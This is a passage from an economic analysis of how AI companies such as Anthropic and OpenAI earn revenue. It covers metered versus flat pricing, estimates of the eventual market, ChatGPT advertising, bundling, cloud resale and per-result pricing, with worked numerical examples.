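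The business half of OpenAI's revenue includes flat-rate ChatGPT seats as well as API and Codex use, so OpenAI's split between consumers and businesses can't be compared directly with Anthropic's split between subscriptions and metered use.

OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Including $2.6 billion of share-based pay would bring the third-quarter loss to $13.5 billion.

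The run rate then stayed at $50 billion, at least for a while. That was about 20% below OpenAI's internal target, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. Forlini, citing anonymous sources quoted in *The Wall Street Journal*, attributes the shortfall partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. According to Landymore, insiders said that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI responded that its business run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that it was still very early in realizing the technology's economic potential.

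The number of paying users may have levelled off too. It was nearly 100 million in the third quarter, according to 孙, and just over 100 million in December.

### Revenue per paying customer

OpenAI gained about 22 million paying users in the third quarter, according to 孙, so it averaged about 89 million over the quarter. Its $5 billion in consumer revenue includes about $250 million from advertising, at the rate OpenAI reported in August. The remaining $4.75 billion comes to $18 a month per paying user.

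That is probably too low, because the 89 million seem to include business users, whose payments are counted in the other half of revenue. If business users were still 15% of paying users, as in February, there were about 75 million consumer subscribers, who paid an average of $21 a month. Either way, the average is close to the $20 price of ChatGPT Plus. The lower payments from subscribers on the $8 Go plan roughly offset the higher payments from those on the Pro plans.

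Anthropic does not publish its number of subscribers, so the nearest comparison is with its 40 million smaller customers, who paid about $9.2 billion over 12 months.

| Customers | Revenue | Number | Revenue per customer per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer subscribers, third quarter of 2026 | about $4.75 billion | 75 to 89 million | $18 to $21 |
| Anthropic customers below $100,000, year to September 2026 | $9.2 billion | about 40 million | $19 |
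| Anthropic customers at $100,000 or more, same year | $26.1 billion | 11,900 | about $183,000 |

Smaller customers bring in similar amounts at the two companies, and Anthropic's lead comes from its 11,900 large customers. But the $19 is probably lower than what a typical small customer pays in a month of use, because someone who subscribed for a single month counts as a full customer, and Anthropic has grown so fast that many of the 40 million joined recently. The 40 million also include developers and small companies that pay by the token.

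A large customer is usually a company, not a person. A monthly bill of $183,000 would cover about 2,400 office workers at $75 each, the most that Claude Enterprise users without the coding tool spend on average, or about 120 people who spend as much as the heaviest 5% of coders.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in more than how they charge, so comparing them can't show whether metering earns more than flat pricing. Anthropic mainly sells coding agents to companies, which can justify a large bill if the software saves an employee's time. OpenAI has many more users who ask a chatbot a few questions a day. With metered pricing, the light user in the earlier example would pay about $8 a month, less than half of what ChatGPT's subscribers pay on average, so flat pricing probably earns more from these customers.

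The total revenue of the two companies is also hard to compare because they count cloud sales differently. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), Anthropic's $17 billion includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of those channels. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies and it counted only 20 cents of each of those dollars, its third-quarter revenue would fall from $17.0 billion to $14.3 billion, and its lead over OpenAI would shrink from $7 billion to $4.3 billion.

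### Variable revenue and fixed commitments

Metered revenue can fall as easily as it rises. According to Kahn, much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

Anthropic's largest costs are much harder to change. Rijo reports that by early November the company had agreed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. About half falls due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount, even if it doesn't need the capacity.

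Sacra reports that Anthropic has $69.8 billion in payments due in the 12 months after September. A year of revenue at its third-quarter level would total $67.8 billion, which would not cover those payments, let alone salaries, so Anthropic needs to keep growing.

At Sacra's estimated run rate of $80 billion, Anthropic would have $10.2 billion left after the payments. If metered customers, who provide about 79% of revenue, then cut their spending by a fifth, revenue would fall by $12.6 billion and Anthropic would be $2.4 billion short. It could use the idle chips for research, but that would bring in no money until the research produced something to sell. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a shortfall of that size for a long time. A fall in demand that lasted for years would be more dangerous, because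 the commitments grow.

OpenAI faces a similar problem with less revenue. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

Some organizations have already cut back because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Others may leave if their AI provider starts competing with them. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product.

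Anthropic may also choose to lose customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms. It estimated that such customers supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Enforcing the rules strictly would cost it much of that money.

Flat subscriptions bring in steadier revenue than metered billing. A subscriber who uses Claude half as much in August still pays the full price, while a company on metered billing pays half as much from the first day of lower use.

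Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to sign more companies to multi-year committed contracts to make its metered revenue steadier. Its revenue under contract but not yet earned rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. The September total equals less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate and about a fifth of the computing payments due over the following year.

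## Estimating the eventual market from today's prices

The simplest forecast of the AI market multiplies the number of people who might subscribe by $20 a month. This is probably too low, because a typical customer pays $20 and the heaviest users would pay much more. The size of the underestimate depends on how many heavy users there are and how much companies can charge them given the competition.

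### Why the flat price is a poor guide

In the earlier example, multiplying the 100 customers by $20 gives $2,000 a month. Once the company sold its heavy users a larger plan, the same customers paid $7,676, almost four times as much.

There is a similar gap at Anthropic. Its smaller customers, who pay an average of $19 a month, provide only about a quarter of its revenue. The rest comes mostly from companies, so part of the gap reflects how many people those companies employ, not how much each person uses.

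The $20 price was also set before agents were in wide use. At list prices, the programmer who gives an agent 20 tasks each working day uses about $1,260 worth of service a month, compared with about $8 for someone who asks ten questions a day. A forecast based on $20 a month therefore leaves out most of the usage that agents add.

### An example with one billion subscribers

If AI companies together had one billion subscribers paying $20 a month, they would bring in $240 billion a year. One billion is about ten times the number of people who pay for ChatGPT now. For comparison, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion in July.

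Now suppose that 5% of the subscribers, or 50 million people, move to metered billing and spend $500 a month each. They bring in $300 billion a year. The other 950 million still pay $20 and bring in $228 billion, so the total is $528 billion. In general,

annual revenue = 12 × subscribers × [(1 − *h*) × flat price + *h* × metered spending]

where *h* is the share of heavy users and metered spending is what each of them pays per month. The table gives annual revenue for a billion subscribers and a flat price of $20.

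| Monthly spending per heavy user | 1% heavy users | 5% heavy users | 10% heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $250 billion | $288 billion | $336 billion |
| $200 | $262 billion | $348 billion | $456 billion |
| $500 | $298 billion | $528 billion | $816 billion |
| $1,500 | $418 billion | $1,128 billion | $2,016 billion |

The estimate depends heavily on guesses about a small group of heavy users. At $500 a month, each additional 1% of subscribers who become heavy users adds about $58 billion a year. Raising the flat price from $20 to $25 would add about the same, but only if none of the other 950 million subscribers cancelled. If the companies also metered light users, and each paid $8 a month, the total would fall from $528 billion to $391 billion.

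Current spending gives some idea of which cells are realistic. In YipitData's American panel, the top 1% of consumers who pay for AI spend about $900 a month. If 1% of the billion subscribers spent that much, the total would be $346 billion, although some of the panel's spending goes to automation and creative tools rather than chatbots. OpenAI estimates that Codex costs businesses $100 to $200 per developer per month, and the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users at Enterprise customers spend about $1,500.

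Spending $500 a month is therefore plausible for a programmer who relies on agents. The harder assumption is that 50 million people will spend that much. That would require either a large share of the world's programmers or agents that are just as useful in other office jobs. The cost need not be an obstacle, because $6,000 a year pays for itself if it makes an employee who costs $100,000 a year 6% more productive.

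### What it would take to pay for the data centres

Willison used a similar calculation to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI had turned to business customers. At $10 to $20 a month, he wrote, they would need 1 to 2 billion subscribers for four years to cover $1 trillion of infrastructure. One billion people paying $20 for 48 months would bring in $960 billion. If employers paid $200 a month per person, 100 million people would be enough.

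The $1 trillion figure may be too low. Montgomery Investment Management's *A value investor’s framework for AI* puts the commitments of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave at more than $1.73 trillion. Covering that in four years would take 1.8 billion people paying $20 a month, which is 1.5 times the number who now use ChatGPT each week, most of whom don't pay. Some of this capacity will serve other purposes, such as ordinary cloud computing, but Willison's calculation leaves out salaries and research.

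His numbers are good evidence that consumer plans alone can't pay for the data centres, but not that businesses will, because the amount companies have chosen to spend on infrastructure doesn't show what customers are willing to pay.

### Estimates that start from wages

Other estimates are based on the work that AI might do, not on subscription prices. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specializes in valuing companies, starts with what businesses spend. According to Montgomery, publicly traded companies worldwide had operating costs of about $65 trillion in 2025, and American employees received about $13 trillion in pay and benefits. AI can't replace raw materials such as rubber or wheat, so Damodaran concentrates on labour. His estimates of the possible market range from under $1 trillion to over $10 trillion a year.

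Much of that range depends on whether AI remains a tool or replaces workers, a distinction the investor Howard Marks also drew (Business Today, 2026). A tool that makes someone who earns $100,000 a year 20% more productive is worth at most about $20,000 a year to the employer, while an agent that does the whole job could be worth up to $100,000.

Damodaran's range also depends on which workers and industries AI reaches. Highly paid knowledge workers receive about half of American pay, or $6.5 trillion. Software and financial services, where AI is spreading fastest, account for less than a fifth of operating costs worldwide. The billion-subscriber example is modest by this measure, since its heavy users spend $300 billion a year, under 5% of what American knowledge workers alone earn.

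Anthropic's own figure is far larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company planned to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would earn if it made every possible sale. Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, and its total was more than twice the combined pay of American workers.

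Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that professional investors would treat the number as a kind of mission statement. He expects them to pay more attention to nearer targets, such as Anthropic's reported aim of almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. About 33 million people spending $500 a month would produce that much. Damodaran was harsher about bankers' $22 trillion estimate for SpaceX's AI business, calling it "more hallucination than estimate".

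The price of a job falls when a machine can do it, which weakens any estimate based on wages. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 to review a contract, and an AI service can do the same review with $4 of computing. If competition pushes the price down to $8, the customer saves $392 and the AI companies take in 2% of the lawyer's fee. Their revenue would match the lawyer's old fees only if customers ordered 50 times as many reviews.

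If the AI market grew as large as the highest estimates, it could also provoke resistance. Damodaran told The Decoder that if AI did replace whole jobs, "half of white-collar workers" could lose theirs. He expects some governments to respond with rules that preserve jobs or make employers keep paying the people they replace, and perhaps with taxes on AI income. These measures would make replacing workers less profitable.

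### What investors' valuations require

A company's market value can also be used to estimate how much revenue it would need to justify that value. Damodaran's *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) does this for Anthropic, using the $2 trillion at which investors were rumoured to value it before it sold shares. He assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year and that the company eventually keeps 30% of its revenue as operating profit after tax.

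At 10% a year, a company worth $2 trillion today has to be worth $5.2 trillion in ten years. Montgomery infers that Damodaran values the mature company at about 14.5 times its yearly profit, so the company would need a profit of about $360 billion and revenue of $1.2 trillion. If the market takes 15 years to mature, the revenue needed rises to almost $2 trillion. For the whole industry, Damodaran assumes a market value of $5 trillion and a lower margin of 20%, and estimates that it would need $5 trillion of revenue within ten years. AI products bring in less than $250 billion a year now.

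| Revenue target | People needed at $20 a month | People needed at $500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| $240 billion (the basic example) | 1 billion | 40 million |
| $1.2 trillion (Anthropic, in ten years) | 5 billion | 200 million |
| $5 trillion (all AI companies, in ten years) | 21 billion | 833 million |

Meeting the industry's revenue target with $20-a-month subscriptions would take more than twice as many subscribers as there are people. Investors must therefore already expect much more revenue than flat consumer plans could bring in, though they could be wrong about how much more. Bernstein and Cummings, two economists who think AI shares are in a bubble, write that the revenue needed to justify the industry's spending looks "implausibly large" (*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, 2026).

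Damodaran's own forecast for Anthropic is close to what the rumoured price required. 金融界's *"幼儿园小朋友"要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that he expects revenue of almost $1 trillion by 2036 and values the company at $1.48 trillion. His best case is $1.5 trillion of revenue and his worst is $200 billion. He has read the prospectus, so a range that wide suggests how uncertain any forecast is. Even to reach the middle figure, revenue would have to grow by about 40% a year for ten years, from $35.3 billion in the 12 months to September.

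### Use that nobody would pay for by the token

The most direct objection is that heavy users consume so much because extra use costs them nothing, so multiplying their current use by API prices would greatly overestimate the market. In the 100-customer example, a heavy user consumed 160 units on the uncapped plan, which would come to $480 at $3 each. At that price, the same user would buy only 100 units, for $300.

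The $500 estimate for the programmer with $1,260 of use already assumes that they would drop 60% of it, but real users might cut back more. If the programmer dropped 90%, they would spend $126. If 5% of a billion subscribers did the same, the total would be $304 billion instead of $528 billion, and most of the supposed hidden market would disappear.

There are reasons to expect a large drop. Besides the finding that only 18% of spending on coding tokens led to code that reached users, Noahpinion cites a finding by Jellyfish, a company that tracks AI use, that extra tokens quickly stop producing much more software. The same article quotes John Loeber, who thinks many companies are wasting money on swarms of agents. He says his own engineers get a lot out of AI but would struggle to use more than $5,000 of it each per month. Although Loeber is criticizing waste, his figure is still ten times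 the amount in the example.

Spending by Claude Enterprise customers is better evidence of the eventual market than subscriptions are, because these customers already pay API prices. Many are still experimenting, though, so their spending after they set firm budgets will be a better guide to the long-run market than anything available now.

### Open-weight models and other rivals

A customer's willingness to pay limits the price only if there is no cheaper way to get the same work done. Increasingly there is, thanks to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. Competition among the companies that host these models keeps their prices close to cost. The most that a provider of a better model can charge for a task is

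highest price = price of the task on the rival model + value of the better result

Suppose an agent task costs $3 on a leading model and 50 cents on an open-weight one. The leading model succeeds 90% of the time and the open-weight model 80%, and each failure wastes $10 of a programmer's time. The higher success rate is worth 10% × $10 = $1 per task, so the buyer would pay at most $1.50 for the leading model and switches to the open-weight one. If each failure costs $200 because faulty code reaches paying customers, the higher success rate is worth $20. The buyer then stays with the leading model at $3, and its provider could charge up to $20.50.

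Open-weight models should therefore hold down prices most for routine work. If the heavy users in the billion-subscriber example sent half of their work to models that cost a sixth as much, each would spend $292 a month instead of $500. Total revenue would fall to $403 billion, and the leading companies would get $378 billion of it.

Damodaran expects the market to split in a similar way. In mass-market AI, where products are basic and similar, the companies with the lowest costs should win. Premium products that replace expensive labour should keep higher prices, especially if they are built around a customer's own data and are therefore harder to replace. He expects subscriptions to dominate the first market and metered pricing to dominate the second, as in the example of 950 million flat subscribers and 50 million metered ones.

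*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's third-quarter growth partly to businesses that switched to cheaper open models, along with OpenAI's gains and a shortage of computing capacity. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of such switching was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Brunicki thinks cheap open models adapted to one industry, such as law or accounting, could take much of the market that Anthropic counts as its own.

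Competition doesn't always lower the price of the best models. Willison points out that in April 2026, OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as it had for GPT-5.4. Prices have fallen since. The leading companies can raise prices when they are clearly ahead, but a lead seldom lasts long. Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody could make a three- or five-year bet in AI because a competitor might jump ahead at any time.

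### Falling token prices and rising use

Cheaper tokens reduce revenue unless customers buy enough extra ones to make up for it. If the price falls by a fraction *d*, spending stays the same when use is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *d*). A 20% price cut therefore requires 25% more use. The price of a given level of capability falls by roughly 70% in a year, which requires 3.3 times as much use.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks token use can grow enough to more than offset price cuts. He told Morningstar about data from Vercel, which hosts websites and gives developers access to AI models. In July 2026, its customers' token use was up 59% and the average price per token was down 13.6%, so spending rose by 37%. Rolfes calls this the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes spend more on something when it becomes cheaper.

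The lower price didn't necessarily cause the increase. After a 13.6% price cut, use would have to rise only 16% to keep spending level, and Vercel's customers were probably also building new products and giving agents longer tasks. If the price cut alone had caused the increase, the elasticity would be about 3, while most published estimates are near 1.

Suppose the price per token halves in the billion-subscriber example. With an elasticity of 1, heavy users buy twice as many tokens and still spend $500 a month, so total revenue stays at $528 billion. With an elasticity of 0.5, they spend $354 and total revenue falls to $440 billion. With an elasticity of 1.5, they spend $707 and total revenue rises to $652 billion. New kinds of work for agents could raise revenue in all three cases.

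### Budgets and profits

American companies expected to spend $170 a month per employee on AI in 2026. That would easily cover a company where 5% of employees spent $500 and the rest had $20 plans, which averages $44 per employee, but not one where every employee spent $500.

Budgets will probably grow only if the spending produces visible savings. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in July 2026 that AI had not yet generated returns on investment (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*). Companies that share his view can cap spending per employee long before another token is worth less than it costs.

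Providers would spend between $45 billion and $144 billion of the heavy users' $300 billion on serving them, if serving takes 15 to 48 cents per dollar of list price, as Anthropic's accounts suggest. On flat $20 plans, the same people would pay only $12 billion for the same use, and the providers would lose at least $33 billion on them. Metering would therefore raise profit by as much as it raised revenue, if customers used the service as much as before.

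The cost of research and new chips comes on top of serving costs. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Rolfes estimated its gross margin at 44% and thought it needed about 70% to meet its commitments. His *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at a gross margin of 40% to 50%, to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. It would need less revenue at a higher margin and more if there were a price war. Damodaran warns that rapid growth on thin margins can destroy value.

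### How much of the value companies keep

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate how much more generative AI is worth to American consumers than they pay for it. Their online experiments offered people money to give up generative AI for a month, and the average user wanted about $98. Multiplying that by 82 million adult users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of about $97 billion for 2024. The leading companies' revenue from generative AI in the US was about $7 billion that year.

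A newer estimate is higher. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the annual value to American consumers at $172 billion by early 2026.

These figures support the claim that prices understate what AI is worth, and they suggest that ordinary users, like programmers with agents, keep a large surplus. But companies could not collect most of it. The experiments measured how much money people would want in exchange for giving up every AI assistant, and someone who wouldn't give up chatbots for $98 might refuse to pay $5 extra for ChatGPT over Gemini. People also tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. And $98 is an average, so a company that charged everyone that much would lose the customers who value the service less.

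Past innovations suggest that AI companies will capture only a small share of the benefit from their technology. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that businesses captured about 2% of the benefit from the new technology they developed in the American economy outside farming between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% of the gains at first, and their extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices.

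If AI developers kept 2% of the value AI creates, their industry would be large, but not large enough to justify the largest claims. If AI created $30 trillion of value a year, the size of the market Anthropic reportedly described, developers would keep about $600 billion. Nordhaus's figure is for profit above a normal return on investment. Revenue would be higher because it also has to cover chips, electricity and staff. If that profit were 30% of revenue, the margin Damodaran assumes for Anthropic, revenue would be $2 trillion.

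AI companies might keep a larger share of the value they create than the historical average. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and metered billing, unlike a single flat price, lets them charge more to the customers who benefit most. But their advantage fades much faster than 20% a year, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. To keep its share, a company has to train a better model before its rivals catch up, and pay for that training out of the same profit.

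## Earning from AI inside other products

Companies can also earn from AI without charging the people who use it. An advertiser may pay to appear beside an answer, or an employer may pay more for an office package that now includes an assistant. Companies usually record this income as advertising or software revenue, so most counts of the AI market leave it out.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and shows them to people on the Free and Go plans. In early tests, the ads appeared below answers and never beside sensitive topics, according to Sacra's *Flat ChatGPT Pricing Caps Revenue*.

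By 31 August, fewer than 200 days after the launch, ads had reached a run rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the figure at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November.

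Ad revenue during a shopping holiday is a poor basis for an annual figure. A week at a run rate of $3 billion instead of $2 billion adds only about $19 million. If the rate rose steadily between the reported figures and stays at $3 billion for all of December, ads would bring in about $900 million in 2026, less than 3% of the $35 billion OpenAI expects to earn in total.

The number of advertisers has grown faster than their spending. It passed 100,000 in October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Average annual spending per advertiser fell from about $50,000 at the August run rate to about $20,000 at the $2 billion run rate. Many of the newcomers are probably smaller businesses trying out the ads.

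About 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay. For each of them, $2 billion a year in ad revenue comes to about 15 cents a month. This is a rough average, because Go subscribers also see ads and some countries have no ads. If serving costs a quarter of list price, someone who asks ten short questions a day on GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, costs about 50 cents a month to serve. Ads would cover less than a third of that.

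OpenAI can also lose subscribers by improving its free plan. If one free user in 130 would otherwise have paid $20 a month for Plus, OpenAI loses as much subscription revenue as it earns from showing ads to all 130.

Advertising income depends on what people ask about, not on how much computing they use. A question about running shoes may attract an ad worth several cents and use only a few hundred tokens. An agent that fixes bugs overnight uses millions of tokens while nobody is there to see an ad.

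Anthropic has no ads, and its prospectus gives no sign that it plans any, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Claude also has a much smaller audience than ChatGPT or Gemini. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% would use Gemini and 5.4%, or roughly 16 million people, would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Even if ads brought in $20 a year from each Claude user, they would add about $320 million a year, or 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

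### Advertising at Google and Meta

Google shows AI-written answers above many of its search results. Users pay nothing, and Google still earns most of its search revenue when someone clicks on an ad. The answers add a computing cost to each search and may change how often people search or click.

Suppose 1,000 searches produce 30 ad clicks at $1 each, and an AI answer costs Google 0.2 cents. If the answers lead people to search 10% more and click at the same rate, Google earns $33 and spends $2.20 on the answers, which leaves it 80 cents more than the original $30. If searches rise 10% but clicks fall to 27 per 1,000 because people already found what they wanted in the answers, Google is left with $27.50, or $2.50 less than before. It breaks even at about 29.3 clicks per 1,000 searches.

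Google told investors in 2025 that its AI answers had led to more than 10% more searches of the kinds that show them, and that ads on those searches earned about as much as before. By those figures, ads on the extra searches would cover the cost of the answers as long as the answers stay cheap to produce.

Meta uses AI to choose which ads to show on Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers often bid for a result, such as a sale, and Meta ranks ads partly by how likely each person is to respond. If a shop pays $20 per sale and one in 1,000 people who see the ad buys something, each showing earns Meta an average of 2 cents. If a better model finds people more likely to buy, raising the rate to 1.05 in 1,000, each showing earns 2.1 cents, and Meta makes 5% more from the same number of ads.

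In January 2026, Meta told investors that improvements to these models had raised clicks on Facebook ads by 3.5% in the previous quarter, and sales and other results from Instagram ads by more than 1%. Meta's advertising revenue that quarter was about $58 billion, so a 1% increase would be worth about $580 million. That is more than ChatGPT's new, fast-growing ad business brings in each quarter, which is $500 million at its annual run rate of $2 billion.

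### Raising the price of a whole package

With bundling, a software company adds AI to a package that customers already buy and raises the price for everyone. In January 2025, Google included its Gemini assistant in its Workspace office plans and raised the price of the Business Standard plan from $12 to $14 per user per month. Gemini had previously been a $20 optional extra.

A $2 increase for every user brings in as much as a $20 extra bought by one user in ten. In general,

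break-even share of buyers = price increase ÷ price of the optional extra

If fewer than 10% of users would have bought the extra, the higher package price brings in more revenue. But the bundle also costs more to provide, because everyone can use the assistant. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are keen and cost $5 a month each to serve, while the other 900 cost 25 cents each once they have access. The optional extra makes a profit of $1,500 a month and the bundle makes $1,275. The bundle would still make sense if it kept a few customers from moving to a rival.

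Microsoft announced in December 2025 that it would raise the price of Microsoft 365 E3, a package for large companies, from $36 to $39 per user in July 2026. If its costs didn't change, Microsoft would gain as long as fewer than one customer in 13 left. Few companies would replace their email and document software to save $3 per employee. Microsoft includes light AI features in the package but charges extra for more expensive ones, and it still sells its full Copilot assistant under a separate licence.

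### Selling models through cloud companies

Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly from Anthropic. The cost appears on the cloud bill they already pay. The cloud company collects the money, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

In 2025, Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion of services through Amazon and Google, or 47% of its revenue, according to a Reuters report on a draft of its prospectus, cited in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026). Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Cloud companies' share of Anthropic's sales rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). That 48% comes to $7.8 billion. If the fee stayed at 16%, Anthropic paid about $1.25 billion in fees on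 those sales.

Whether the fee is worth paying depends on how many of these customers would have bought from Anthropic anyway. Anthropic spends about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving, so it keeps about 85 cents of each dollar sold directly and 69 cents of each dollar sold through a cloud company. Selling through the cloud companies is more profitable if at least 19% of those sales would otherwise not have happened. That seems plausible, because large companies often take months to approve a new supplier.

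Anthropic also takes on risks by relying on Amazon and Google, which were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed it at the end of 2025. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, and they sell competing models. The prospectus warns that this could affect how they allocate computing capacity and which products they promote.

Amazon earns from Anthropic in other ways too. By June 2026, it had invested $18 billion in the company, and Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes. In one quarter in the first half of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic stake than from advertising, according to Rijo. That income came mostly from a rise in the value of its Anthropic shares, which could reverse, and not from customers paying for AI.

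According to 龙, OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic inflates its revenue by billions of dollars because it counts the full price of cloud sales. Anthropic says this follows accounting rules because it sets the price and provides the service.

The effect is larger than in the earlier example, which assumed a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies. If the true share was still 48% in the third quarter, recording only 20 cents of each cloud dollar, Futurum Group's figure for OpenAI, would reduce Anthropic's revenue from $17.0 billion to $10.5 billion, close to OpenAI's $10 billion. Subtracting only the 16-cent fee would leave $15.7 billion, which is a better measure of what Anthropic receives from customers because it keeps 84 cents of each cloud dollar and pays for the computing itself.

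### Buying tokens and selling finished work

Software companies that use other firms' models buy tokens but charge their customers in units that are easier to understand. A lawyer might pay for a seat, or buy credits and use one for a single clause and ten for a full contract. A company can also charge for a finished task, such as a research report, or only for a result. Intercom, which makes customer-support software, charges 99 cents for each query its AI resolves, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook*.

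These prices are easier for customers to predict, but the software company pays the extra cost when a job uses more tokens than expected. According to Bessemer, AI companies typically keep 50% to 60% of revenue after the direct costs of the service, compared with 80% to 90% for ordinary software.

The risk is largest with a fee per result, because the company also pays for attempts that fail. Profit per fee is

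profit = fee − (token cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed) − other costs

Suppose each attempt to answer a support query uses 20 cents of tokens, two thirds of attempts succeed, and hosting and support add 15 cents per resolved query. Tokens then cost 30 cents per resolved query, and the company keeps 54 cents of its 99-cent fee, a 55% margin in the middle of Bessemer's range.

| | Token cost per attempt | Queries resolved | Token cost per fee | Profit per fee | Margin |
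|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.20 | 67% | $0.30 | $0.54 | 55% |
| Tokens per query double | $0.40 | 67% | $0.60 | $0.24 | 24% |
| Tokens double, more queries resolved | $0.40 | 80% | $0.50 | $0.34 | 34% |
| Tokens triple | $0.60 | 67% | $0.90 | −$0.06 | −6% |

If token use doubles, the customer pays the same but profit falls by more than half. A model that thinks longer could have this effect, and resolving more queries would recover only part of the lost profit. A tokenizer change that produces 30% more tokens for the same text, as in Claude 4.7, would reduce the margin from 55% to 45%.

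Differences between individual queries average out, so the main risk is a change that affects every query at once. The company can respond by using a cheaper model, limiting the number of steps or raising its fee when contracts renew.

The company can also charge for tokens separately at cost. With a 69-cent fee plus tokens, the customer in the example pays 99 cents at first and $1.29 after the tokens double. The company's margin falls to 42%, but it still earns 54 cents per query. Similarly, according to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the sales-research software company Clay charges fixed prices for models with predictable costs and passes on the token cost of expensive reasoning models without a markup. Clay adopted this system after losing money for years on one group of customers because it had priced its credits too low.

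A16z advises software companies to charge for results if they can measure them reliably, for recognizable pieces of work if they can't, and for tokens only if they sell access to a model. One reason it gives is that when models get cheaper, a company that charges per piece of work can keep part of the saving. If a research report sells for $5 and its token cost falls from $1 to 50 cents, the seller earns 50 cents more per report, which a customer paying for tokens would have kept.

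Because a16z invests in software companies, it benefits when they have higher margins. As evidence of what buyers want, it cites a survey of 50 technical buyers, in which 27 preferred credits tied to recognizable work and 14 preferred tokens. The sample is small, and the question described the well-designed kind of credits that a16z recommends. Bessemer, which also invests in these companies, tells founders to raise their prices until customers say they need to think about it. Both firms may be right about what is profitable for sellers, but buyers should get quotes for the same work priced in tokens before agreeing.

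Charging for results also requires agreement on what counts as a result. If someone stops replying to a support assistant, their silence could mean that the answer worked or that they gave up. A seller paid per resolved query has a reason to count both as resolved. For sales meetings or recovered debts, the customer may argue that its own staff did most of the work.

### How much income AI causes

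A company that earns more after adding AI to a product might have earned more anyway. The most reliable way to find out is a holdout test, in which the company withholds the AI feature from a randomly chosen group and compares revenue per user with and without it. If users with AI ad ranking bring in $10.20 each and the holdout group brings in $10.00 each, the feature appears to add 2% to revenue.

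Advertising budgets can make a holdout test misleading. Suppose an advertiser has a $100 budget and would normally spend $50 on each of two equal groups of users. If AI improves the ads in one group, the advertiser may spend $55 there and $45 on the other. AI would appear to have raised revenue by 22%, but the advertiser would still have spent $100 in total. Tests that divide advertisers or whole regions into groups avoid part of this problem, though they need more data.

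A short test also can't measure how many users the company might lose if it had no AI, because they might take months to move to a rival with better answers. For Google, preventing that loss may be worth more than any extra clicks.

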